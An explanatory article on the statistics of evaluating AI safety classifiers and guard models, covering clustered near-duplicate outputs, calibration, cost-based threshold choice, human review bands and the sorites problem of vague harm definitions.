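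The bootstrap also needs enough families. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from only ten templates, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. The intervals contained it 53% of the time for 40 programming tasks from two repositories, and never when all 40 tasks came from one repository. With only one family, every draw produces the same data, so the bootstrap shows no variation.

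Correcting for families doesn't always change the conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well safety evaluations of image generators handle harms specific to particular cultures, has 10,709 prompts built from 1,452 underlying harms. The main gap it measured was 0.82 when each prompt counted separately and 0.80 when the researchers first averaged the results within 1,410 groups. The interval for the grouped result, 0.74 to 0.86, is far from zero. Grouping removed most of the nominal sample size, but the conclusion held because more than a thousand groups remained and none was dominant.

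A developer who wants to know only how the classifier did on a fixed list needs none of these corrections. On this list it missed exactly 60 of 100 harmful outputs, and uncertainty arises only when someone uses that result to predict what will happen with other outputs. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others showing that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled, not just on whether related cases behave alike.

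### Finding the families

The most reliable way to identify families is to record where each output came from. CuRSE-Bench's builders knew which underlying harm each prompt expressed, and Redwood knew which handwritten example each GPT-3 paraphrase came from. A developer who combines several datasets or collects outputs from live traffic often lacks such a record and has to reconstruct the families from the texts.

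The simplest measure is text overlap, the share of characters or words that two texts have in common. It easily links "The door closed on his fingers" with "The door shut on his fingers". But it also links the first sentence with "The door closed on his coat", which describes no injury, and may miss its link to "His hand was in the frame when it slammed".

A program can use embeddings to find related outputs that share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program groups texts whose lists are close together. However, "The door just missed his fingers" may have a list close to those of sentences in which the door hits his fingers, because they are about the same things.

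The method and cut-off used to identify near-copies can considerably change how many are found. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of how consistently language models refuse harmful requests, removed near-copies from AdvBench by text overlap, with a cut-off of 0.9, and kept 491 of the 520 requests. *Intent Laundering* reports that the share of AdvBench requests with a near-copy rises from 11% at a cut-off of 0.99 to about 89% at 0.85, and notes that no cut-off is generally accepted.

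A similarity cut-off doesn't by itself determine which outputs belong to the same family, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. Consider "The door closed on his fingers", "The door closed on his hand" and "The gate closed on his hand". Suppose that each sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to the next, and that the first and last have a similarity of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.85, a rule that adds a sentence to a family if it is similar to any member produces one family, while a rule that requires every pair in a family to be similar produces two. Both rules produce three families at a cut-off of 0.95 and one at 0.75.

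If a stricter cut-off splits the door sentences into six families of ten, the miss rate by family at a threshold of 0.55 rises from 2.4% to 13%, because the classifier misses six of 46 families. The miss rate by output stays at 60%, and only its error bars change. A family count is therefore hard to interpret without the rule that produced it. A developer can show how much the result depends on that rule by reporting it at several cut-offs.

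People can judge whether two sentences describe the same event, but they can't compare every pair. Even the door example, with only 1,100 outputs, has 604,450 possible pairs. A practical compromise is to have a program propose families and ask people to check the largest ones, which affect the result most.

People and embeddings judge meaning, but the design effect depends on whether the classifier's errors occur together. If a weak classifier treats "shut" and "closed" quite differently, its errors on two sentences with the same meaning will be only loosely related. A strong classifier may make the same mistake on stories about doors, gates and car boots. A developer can therefore group outputs into families by meaning, but has to estimate ρ from the classifier's verdicts, and ρ may change when the developer replaces the classifier.

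Broad categories are a poor substitute for families. Qiu grouped 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. The design effect seemed to fit the results well, even though the apparent clustering came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulty levels between samples, not from problems with a shared origin. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix varied, compared with 99% when Qiu kept it fixed. Similarly, a developer worried that one sample will contain more violence and another more fraud can fix the share of each harm type in advance, then look for families within each type.

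### The Alan Turing Institute's model

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute present a method that jointly finds families of similar prompts and adjusts the results for them. They first checked whether the prompts in 15 popular tests, or parts of tests, form clusters. They used the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. All 15 scored above 0.6. Three parts of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and one part of Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, scored 0.88.

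The model treats the number of families as unknown. It considers many possible numbers, centred on roughly half the number of prompts, and for each one it uses embeddings to divide the prompts into that many families. It assumes that all prompts in a family have the same chance of success and estimates that chance from their pooled results. The overall success rate is then

overall rate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₛ) / *S*,

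where *S* is the number of families and each *p* is one family's success rate. Finally, the model combines the answers for the different values of *S*, giving more weight to those that explain the observed results better. This avoids choosing a similarity cut-off by hand, although the families still depend on what the embeddings treat as similar.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of Garak attacks with 36 to 64 prompts each. They ran each set 25 times on two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Counting each prompt as an independent sample overstated the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, compared with counting the families the method found. The method's average errors in predicting results on held-out prompts were also 4% to 73% smaller than those of methods that ignored families.

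The largest improvement was on prompts that ask for ANSI codes, which control computer terminals and can disrupt other software. When every prompt counted equally, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time on Mamba and 21% on Pythia. The model's main version gave 26% and 24%, which removed most of the difference. When the team grouped the 58 prompts into families that people had identified, the rates were 20% and 23%, so the choice of grouping can change which model looks safer.

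Results with the automatic families were usually close to those with the human-made families, which the team used as a check. On the ANSI prompts, one automatic version predicted better than the human families for both models. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that fixed groups may be unsuitable where it is unclear which prompts are independent. The evidence is still narrow because both language models are very small by current standards, the attack sets are short, and the experiment measured attacks on language models rather than the errors of harm classifiers.

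A more basic objection is that the method changes the quantity it estimates as well as the error bars, because it gives equal weight to each family instead of each prompt. The change from 31% to 26% is therefore not simply a correction, and neither is the change from 60% to 2.4% in the door example. Llewellyn and colleagues call the equal weighting of prompts a source of bias, but whether it is one depends on the intended claim.

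The size of a family in a test is often an accident of how somebody wrote the prompts, and the team presents lower sensitivity to such accidents as an advantage of weighting families equally. This argument is persuasive for a developer who wants to measure distinct weaknesses. A developer who wants to measure harm reaching users needs weights based on traffic, because equal family weights are as arbitrary for that purpose as equal prompt weights. Anyone who only wants valid error bars for the original average can keep that average and use clustered standard errors, provided there are enough families.

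The model's intervals can also be misread. On the ANSI prompts with Mamba, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%, while the new one was 24% to 28%. The new interval is narrower, even though it corrects for overcounting, because the formula averages over the families in the test and makes no allowance for families that another test might have included. It describes how well the team knows the success rate on these particular attacks. An interval for predictions about new kinds of attack would have to include the uncertainty from differences between families, as the Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues does.

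### Sampling the same prompt again

Several answers to one prompt also form a family. They can show that a model behaves inconsistently, which a single answer can't. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seed determines the random choices, and the temperature controls the amount of randomness. Another language model then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

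The label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model should nearly always choose its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of requests still received different labels, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

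The instability was concentrated in borderline cases. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% had unstable labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to a request received the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm had unstable labels. Larsen suggests that the models were uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. If so, one unclear point in the models' training affected dozens of requests.

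Part of the inconsistency came from the grader. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which labelled the answers in the main comparison and was run with some randomness, sometimes gave different labels to exactly identical answers. This happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature 0, and for 1 of the 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who wants to know how much a language model varies therefore also has to grade the same answer more than once.

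Larsen also estimated how many answers a test needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer had the same label as the majority of all 20 answers for 92.5% of requests. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten. These figures somewhat overstate how reliable the smaller samples are, because the samples came from the same 20 answers that defined the majority, so agreement had to reach 100% at 20.

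The majority label is also the wrong thing to measure for some safety questions. If a model refuses 18 times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal", but a user who asks repeatedly will probably get the harmful answer before long. For these questions, a developer needs each prompt's failure rate. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will still produce three clean answers in a row 86% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, most prompts appeared free of failures for several models. Failures are especially easy to miss at temperature 0 because the three answers are often nearly the same.

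Repeated answers do less to improve an overall score. Miller separates two sources of variance, the differences between prompts and the randomness of the answers to each prompt. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each,

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / *K*) / *n*.

More answers per prompt reduce only the second term inside the brackets. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, using two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against treating all *K* × *n* answers as independent.

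Counting each near-identical output as a separate case can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how often a language model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers after training on bad advice. The rate was 27.7% among 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6% when the prompt was the unit of analysis. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 26% to 30%.

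Nadaf drew 50 answers per run to each of eight standard prompts but four to each of the others. The eight prompts therefore supplied more than half of the answers and strongly influenced the rate of 27.7%. Wider error bars show that this rate is less certain than it looks, but they do not change the weight of those eight prompts. A developer who wants all prompts to count equally has to average the answers to each prompt before calculating the overall rate.

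### More families or more rewordings?

A developer who can afford to label 100 outputs could take one from each of 100 families or ten from each of ten. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template, to measure the difference this makes. Every sample contained 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, and only the number of templates changed. The standard deviation measures how much the score varied between samples.

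| Sample of 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four cases, so a reader could not have told from a published error bar that the last sample was much less reliable. With ten templates, a difference of ten points between two systems could easily be due to chance.

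Qiu mainly asked whether a developer can predict this loss of precision before running the test. Using results from 15 original questions, Qiu estimated ρ and predicted how much more the score would vary with ten templates than with 100. The typical prediction was a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor on different questions was 3.52. The simple design-effect formula gave only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of families. The sample from 100 templates included a large part of the available families, so its score varied less than the formula predicts. A developer with only a few dozen families has to account for this limited supply.

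Qiu used only the public results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, to predict how scores would vary for 119 other systems. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The loss was much smaller than with the mathematics problems because tasks from the same repository have less in common.

Qiu recommends estimating ρ from at least 15 families outside the final test, then multiplying the ordinary error bars by the square root of the design effect. Because the information about differences between families comes from outside the test, the method works even when the test contains too few families for a cluster bootstrap. On the more concentrated samples, the widened 95% intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. However, the preliminary mathematics test required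 more model calls than the test it was meant to plan, so it is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the estimate or already has suitable results.

Checking an estimate of ρ requires different families from those used to make it. Qiu first separated the templates but overlooked that those at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions. This didn't affect most results, but it made one of the corrections look better than it was. The equivalent mistake with door sentences would be to tune a classifier on 30 of them and test it on the other 30.

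The correction worked less well for pass@16, which estimates the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. The worst-case count is similar, since a family fails if at least one rewording gets through, so its error bars may need a separate method. A developer who uses that count still has to test several members of each family, because testing one rewording doesn't show whether another would get past the filter.

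## Where should the threshold go when many outputs score close to it?

The threshold should depend on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to flag a harmless one. A developer who can put a number on that can calculate the threshold if the harm scores are calibrated. Large families of near-identical outputs complicate the calculation, because how the developer counts them changes how harmful each threshold's errors seem and how well calibrated the scores seem.

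### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an output is harmful, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false flag (a false positive). Passing the output has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Flagging costs no more than passing when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN, and solving for *p* gives

flag if *p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

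The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. To estimate this, a developer can ask how many legitimate answers it would be worth withholding to stop one harmful answer. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the classifier should flag an output even if it is 95% likely to be harmless. Redwood's threshold of about 0.002 would imply that a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false flag if its scores had been calibrated.

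In the door example, a threshold of 0.55 misses all 60 door sentences. Lowering it to 0.45 catches them but also flags the 50 unrelated harmless outputs in the same score band. If a false flag counts as 1 and a miss as 20, the two thresholds compare as follows.

| Counting rule | Cost at 0.55 | Cost at 0.45 | Harmful share of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| By output | 60 × 20 = 1,200 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 60 of 110 (55%) |
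| By family | 1 × 20 = 20 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 1 of 51 (2%) |

Counting by output strongly favours the lower threshold, while counting by family favours the higher one. The two counts disagree whenever a miss is between 0.83 and 50 times as bad as a false flag, so changing that ratio a little won't resolve the disagreement.

The last column shows why they disagree. A harmful share of 55% is far above 4.8%, and a share of 2% is below it. Calibration compares scores with frequencies, so it depends on what the developer counts. Scores near 0.5 look almost perfectly calibrated if every output counts separately, but they greatly overstate the chance of harm if the family counts once.

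Developers should set a deployed filter's threshold based on how often borderline outputs occur in real traffic, rather than how many rewordings of them the test set contains, because someone is worse off each time the filter shows a harmful output or withholds a harmless one.

To choose between thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, the developer can label a random sample of the outputs that score between them, since the verdict changes only on those outputs. Suppose that 6 of 300 sampled outputs are harmful. That is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, which supports keeping the threshold at 0.55. If 30 of the 300 were harmful, the lower threshold would be better. Before launch, when there is no traffic to sample, the developer can still calculate the break-even point. Here, the lower threshold is better if door sentences appear at least one twentieth as often as harmless outputs with similar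 scores.

Retraining the classifier on a few door sentences may work better than any threshold, because it could raise the family's scores without affecting the 50 harmless outputs.

A developer shouldn't simply set the threshold to 0.048, because the cost rule applies to probabilities and a harm score is often a poor estimate of one. In the example, some of the 950 other harmless outputs may score between 0.048 and 0.2, and the filter would flag all of those. Since none of the 950 is harmful, the true rate of harmful outputs in that group is probably below about 0.3%, regardless of their scores.

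### How well calibrated are guard models?

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, which is the probability the guard gave to the verdict it chose, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

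A guard that is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 80% of the time has a calibration error of 15%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 sets of labelled prompts and responses. On responses, the average error ranged from 11.4% for the best guard, MD-Judge, to 28.0% for the worst. The guards were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

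Calibration also depended on which language model wrote the responses. On responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote them and 49.4% when a model called Solar did. A developer who replaces the model that writes the responses may therefore need a new threshold, even if the guard and the policy stay the same.

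The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds of harm by a constant *T*. If *T* is 2, odds of 1 to 400 become odds of 1 to 20. This doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it matters a great deal at a low threshold. To flag everything with at least a 4.8% chance of harm, a developer would have to flag every output that originally scored 0.0025 or more.

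Temperature scaling helped only modestly when Liu and colleagues chose *T* on one set of prompts and used it everywhere else. It reduced the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method adjusts each guard's scores using its output for a blank input, so it needs no labels. It helped most guards on prompts but raised MD-Judge's error on responses to 33.3%.

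It is unclear whether guards have improved since 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven test sets and found average errors between 8.75% and 25.77%. The lowest was for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting a label directly. These errors can't be compared directly with those in the earlier comparison because the test sets differ. Llama Guard 3, for instance, had an error of 9.51% in this comparison and 24.0% on the responses in the earlier one.

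A guard can rank outputs well and still have badly calibrated scores. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard ranked outputs best on average in the comparison but had a calibration error of 13.84%. On responses from a dataset called SafeRLHF, ShieldGemma's smallest model scored 0.91 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful outputs caught, was only 0.26. A lower threshold would probably have caught many more harmful responses with few extra false alarms. Lek and colleagues used 0.5 for every guard because choosing a better threshold requires knowing what share of outputs are harmful, which developers often don't know.

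Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, were more sceptical of the scores. They tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 official policies. They judged the guards only by their verdicts, partly because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities guards give to words such as "unsafe" are calibrated. On average, the guards missed 52% of harmful social media examples. If a miss is considered 20 times as bad as a false flag, the default settings are probably much too lenient.

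Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which tends to push their scores to the extremes. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to classify with and without reasoning in *Reasoning's Razor*. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5 but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of harmless texts, it caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning made the model nearly certain of many of its mistakes, so no threshold could separate them from its correct verdicts. In one case, the harm score of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Averaging the scores from the two modes kept much of the strength of each.

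*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which a reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1. The paper's own guard, which doesn't reason, had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. A reasoning guard might well score some of the door sentences close to 0 and others close to 1. A lack of scores near the threshold is therefore no evidence that an application has few borderline outputs.

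The expected calibration error can also stay small when the way a family is counted greatly changes the share of harmful outputs. It treats a harm score of 0.48 as 52% confidence in "harmless", so it groups scores just below 0.5 with scores just above it. If the scores in the door example are spread evenly around 0.5, about half of the verdicts in the band are correct whether the family counts as 60 cases or one. The measured error is therefore small either way, even though the harmful share of the band is 55% with 60 cases and 2% with one. To choose a threshold, a developer should compare harm scores directly with the share of harmful outputs, using weights that match traffic.

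Training can improve calibration as well. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that training on paraphrases cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one test set. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a method that trains on groups of versions of the same case, presented in several formats. For each version, the method averages the probability that the guard gives to the correct label on the other versions, then trains the guard to match its confidence to that average. If a guard is certain about one version but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the others, its confidence should fall towards 60%. The training penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence because a human can review an uncertain case. The same approach could make scores within the door family more consistent, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give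 the family when setting the threshold.

### Tuning a threshold on data that contain families

Developers usually choose a threshold on a labelled tuning set and check it on a separate labelled test set. Families make the result fragile because their members cross the threshold almost together. In the door example, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.45 cuts the by-output miss rate from 60% to zero. If an update to the classifier then lowered every score by 0.1, the miss rate would return to 60%.

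A harmless family can distort the threshold too. Many developers start with a limit on false flags instead of a cost ratio, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lek and colleagues cite, gives a good theoretical reason for this. It shows that setting a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the text's probability if it were harmful divided by its probability if it were harmless, catches the most harm at a fixed false-flag rate. But the guarantee requires exact likelihoods, and a guard has only estimates.

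Suppose the limit on false positives is 1% and the tuning set has 1,000 harmless outputs, so the classifier may flag ten of them. If 20 of the 1,000 are rewordings of "The door just missed his fingers", all with scores near 0.6, any threshold below those scores breaks the limit. Because of this one sentence, the developer has to set the threshold around 0.6 or higher and miss every harmful output that scores lower. If such sentences are rare in use, the few false positives this prevents don't justify the extra misses.

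A threshold looks better than it is when near-copies are split between the tuning and test data. Suppose a developer divides the door example in half, counts each output separately and treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false flag. The clear injuries and the harmless outputs divide evenly between the halves, so only the placement of the door family varies.

| Where the 60 door sentences are | Threshold chosen | Miss rate on the test set | False-flag rate on the test set |
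|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in each set | 0.45 | 0% | 5% |
| All in the tuning set | 0.45 | 0% | 5% |
| All in the test set | 0.55 | 75% | 0% |

If the developer assigns individual outputs at random, the tuning set will almost certainly include some door sentences. The chosen threshold then works perfectly on the remaining door sentences, but this shows only that it works on a sentence the developer has already seen. It doesn't show how the threshold would do on sentences in which a gate or a car boot closes on someone's hand, and a family of those might score 0.40.

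The developer can fix this by grouping the outputs into families and assigning each whole family to either the tuning set or the test set. The door family is then in the test set about half the time, and when it is, the 75% miss rate shows how badly the threshold can perform on a kind of sentence absent from tuning. Because a single split may give the reassuring result, the developer should repeat the process with different assignments and report the range. A range from 0% to 75% shows that the data contain too few borderline families to support any particular threshold.

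The same precaution applies to every setting that the developer chooses with labelled data, including the constant in temperature scaling.

### False flags in live traffic

Published rates for deployed classifiers are scarce. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that the classifiers screening conversations with its chatbot Claude raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. If all of them were new, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

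The filter's false-flag rate can't have been much higher than this 0.38% refusal rate, because wrong refusals are a subset of all refusals and nearly all ordinary conversations are presumably harmless. Guards usually have far higher false-flag rates on public test sets, because those sets contain many harmless examples that researchers chose for looking harmful, whereas live traffic consists mostly of easy cases.

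*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, compares production refusal rates in the first week after deployment and calls the final version's rate acceptable. One week is a short test of a threshold because traffic can change.

The successor first screens each exchange with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. A combination of classifiers then checks the exchanges that the probe flags. The cost rule explains why this design can save money without missing much harm. A false flag in the first stage only uses the computing time of a second check. If that is a hundredth as bad as withholding a legitimate answer, and a miss is still 20 times as bad as withholding one, the first threshold should be about 0.0005 instead of 0.048. Whole families of borderline outputs will then reach the second stage, which is acceptable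 as long as that stage can tell the outputs apart.

How often a classifier checks an output also affects the false-flag rate. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* can read an answer one sentence at a time and stop it as soon as the harm score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. The guard scores a long harmless answer many times, and a single high score is enough to stop it, so a threshold that suits complete answers may be too low for sentence-by-sentence checks.

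### Different thresholds for different harms and customers

Missing instructions for making a weapon is worse than missing a description of pinched fingers, so the cost rule gives each category of harm its own threshold. If missing a description of a minor injury is twice as bad as a false flag, the threshold for that category is 0.33. If missing weapon instructions is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 0.001.

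Guards also perform better on some categories than others. On material based on Instagram's policies, Kang and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A separate threshold for the weaker category would help if the guards score its harmful examples higher than its harmless ones, but otherwise they need better training.

Using a separate threshold for each category has two drawbacks. Each category adds another chance of a false flag, so six categories with a false-flag rate of 1% each could together flag up to 6% of harmless outputs. Each threshold is also set using less data. In a category for minor injuries, the door sentences might be nearly all the harmful examples, and a single sentence would then determine the threshold.

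Customers can also differ in how serious false alarms and missed harms are for them. *OpenGuardrails* describes a system that lets each request set the categories to check and the threshold. A bank might check closely for leaked data, while a creative writing site might turn off the filter for political content. The system has preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the scores are calibrated, the cost rule gives the relative weight that each preset places on the two kinds of error.

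| Preset | Threshold | Cost of a miss relative to a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 2.3 times as high |
| Medium | 0.5 | equal |
| High | 0.7 | 0.43 times as high |

None of the presets suits a customer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false flag. The preset names are also easy to misread because they refer to the height of the threshold, while the paper elsewhere uses "high sensitivity" for a setting with a low threshold, which flags more outputs. The developers suggest that larger models have better-calibrated scores but report no calibration measurements, so a customer would have to check what a threshold of 0.3 means on its own traffic.

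Even with identical costs, two customers may need different thresholds because they have different shares of harmful outputs. LLaDA-Guard's score, for example, is a probability only on the assumption that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Where they are not,

true odds of harm = odds implied by the score × odds of harm in the customer's traffic.

Suppose both customers want to flag outputs with at least a 4.8% chance of harm (odds of 1 to 20). If 1% of a customer's traffic is harmful, the odds in its traffic are 1 to 99, and the threshold on the score should be 0.83. If 20% is harmful, the threshold should be 0.17. The correction assumes that the customers differ only in how much harmful text they have, not in what kind, so it fails if one of them runs a site for adventure stories in which doors often close on fingers.

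### Human review between two thresholds

*OpenGuardrails* presents adjustable thresholds as a way to avoid a third label for controversial outputs, which would require expensive human review. But review can be worth the expense if it is limited to the outputs on which the classifier is least reliable. A developer can set two thresholds, pass everything below the lower one, flag everything at or above the upper one, and send the rest to a person. This is called a reject option because the classifier leaves those outputs undecided. C. K. Chow worked out the theory for automatic pattern recognition.

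If a review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than passing when C_R < *p* × C_FN and cheaper than flagging when C_R < (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The two thresholds are therefore

lower threshold = C_R / C_FN

upper threshold = 1 − C_R / C_FP.

If a false flag carries a loss of 1, a miss 20 and a review 0.2, a person should review every output with a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.8. This range narrows as the loss from a review rises, and disappears once that loss exceeds about 0.95. A single threshold of 0.048 is then best.

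In the door example, a band from 0.45 to 0.55 sends 110 outputs to review, at a cost of 22. If the reviewer gives one verdict for the whole door family, only 51 reviews are needed, and the cost falls to 10.2. This is less than the cost of flagging the whole band (50) or passing it (1,200 counted by output, 20 counted by family). Review with one verdict per family is therefore the best choice whichever way the developer counts.

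The saving comes with two risks. One mistaken verdict now affects 60 outputs, and the family may contain a sentence that doesn't belong there, such as "The door just missed his fingers". A reviewer can reduce both risks by reading several members of the family, including the ones least like the rest. Five readings instead of one would bring the total to only 55. In live use, where near-copies arrive over weeks, the developer can store the verdict and apply it to later ones, but this depends on how well the program recognises them.

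Measurements suggest that review can remove a large share of errors. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had an error rate of 17.2% on the full test set. When it referred the half of cases on which it was least confident, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, so the referred half contained about 84% of its errors. Few companies could review half their traffic, but the share that needs review should be much smaller in ordinary use than on a test set full of difficult cases.

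This approach depends on the guard's scores showing how likely it is to be wrong. A reasoning guard that scores nearly everything 0 or 1 would send almost nothing to review, so reviewers would miss most of its mistakes. One alternative is to train a second model to predict whether the guard's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets they had not seen in training. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an error of 20.6% at best, but they usually ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones. A developer could therefore send the 100 lowest-ranked verdicts to review each day, instead of those in a fixed band of scores.

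Disagreement between classifiers can serve the same purpose. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three small language models vote on whether each response was harmful, and used the number of "harmful" votes as a measure of risk. The share of harmful responses rose with the number of votes. For one of the systems they tested, responses flagged by a majority were 16 times as likely to be harmful as responses in general. They recommend the method for sorting responses by risk, not as a complete safeguard. Responses with one or two votes would be natural candidates for review, although three models that share a blind spot could all misjudge a whole family of near-identical responses.

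A chatbot's user can't wait an hour for a reviewer, so in the meantime a live filter must either withhold the output, which does some of the harm of a false flag, or show it and risk a miss. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* suggests sending uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model or a person. The slower model is more practical during a conversation, while human review suits graders, posts that can wait for approval and decisions about how to treat a family from then on. The formulas above also assume that the reviewer can find the right answer, which is impossible if the policy doesn't specify whether a pinched finger is an injury.

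## What if the definition of harm has no sharp boundary?

A policy that forbids describing an injury may not settle whether a pinched finger is one. Part of the difficulty is that words like "harm" have several meanings. Harm can mean only physical damage, or it can include distress and loss of reputation, and a policy can remove that ambiguity by naming the kind it covers. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a word can stay vague even after someone has chosen one of its meanings. The policy in the door example covers only physical injury, and it is still unclear how hard the door has to press before the result counts as an injury.

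### The sorites paradox

Imagine a series of outputs that runs from "The door brushed his fingers" through "pressed", "squeezed" and "pinched" to "The door crushed his fingers". The steps between these verbs are fairly large, so suppose that the outputs give the force instead: "The door closed on his fingers with a force of 1 newton", then 2 newtons, and so on up to 5,000. One newton is about the weight of a small apple, and 5,000 newtons is about the weight of half a tonne. The first output describes no injury and the last one clearly does, yet a single extra newton never seems enough to make the difference. This leads to an argument with an absurd conclusion:

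1. A force of 1 newton does not injure his fingers.
2. If a force of *N* newtons does not injure them, a force of *N* + 1 newtons does not injure them either.
3. Therefore a force of 5,000 newtons does not injure them.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the original, adding one grain of wheat never turns a few grains into a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports that it is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. The argument works equally well in reverse, and then seems to prove that a door injures anyone whose fingers it brushes.

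The argument depends on its second premise, which philosophers call tolerance because the word "injure" seems to tolerate small changes in force. Tolerance concerns small changes in whatever makes the word apply, not small changes in wording. "The door closed on his fingers" and "The door closed on his coat" differ by one word, but nobody expects them to get the same label.

A labeller who works through the series in order faces a practical version of the paradox, known as the forced march. After passing the output with 1 newton, the labeller has no good reason to flag the one with 2, and after passing that, no good reason to flag the one with 3. The labeller must start flagging somewhere to avoid passing the output that crushes fingers, but can't justify starting at any particular point.

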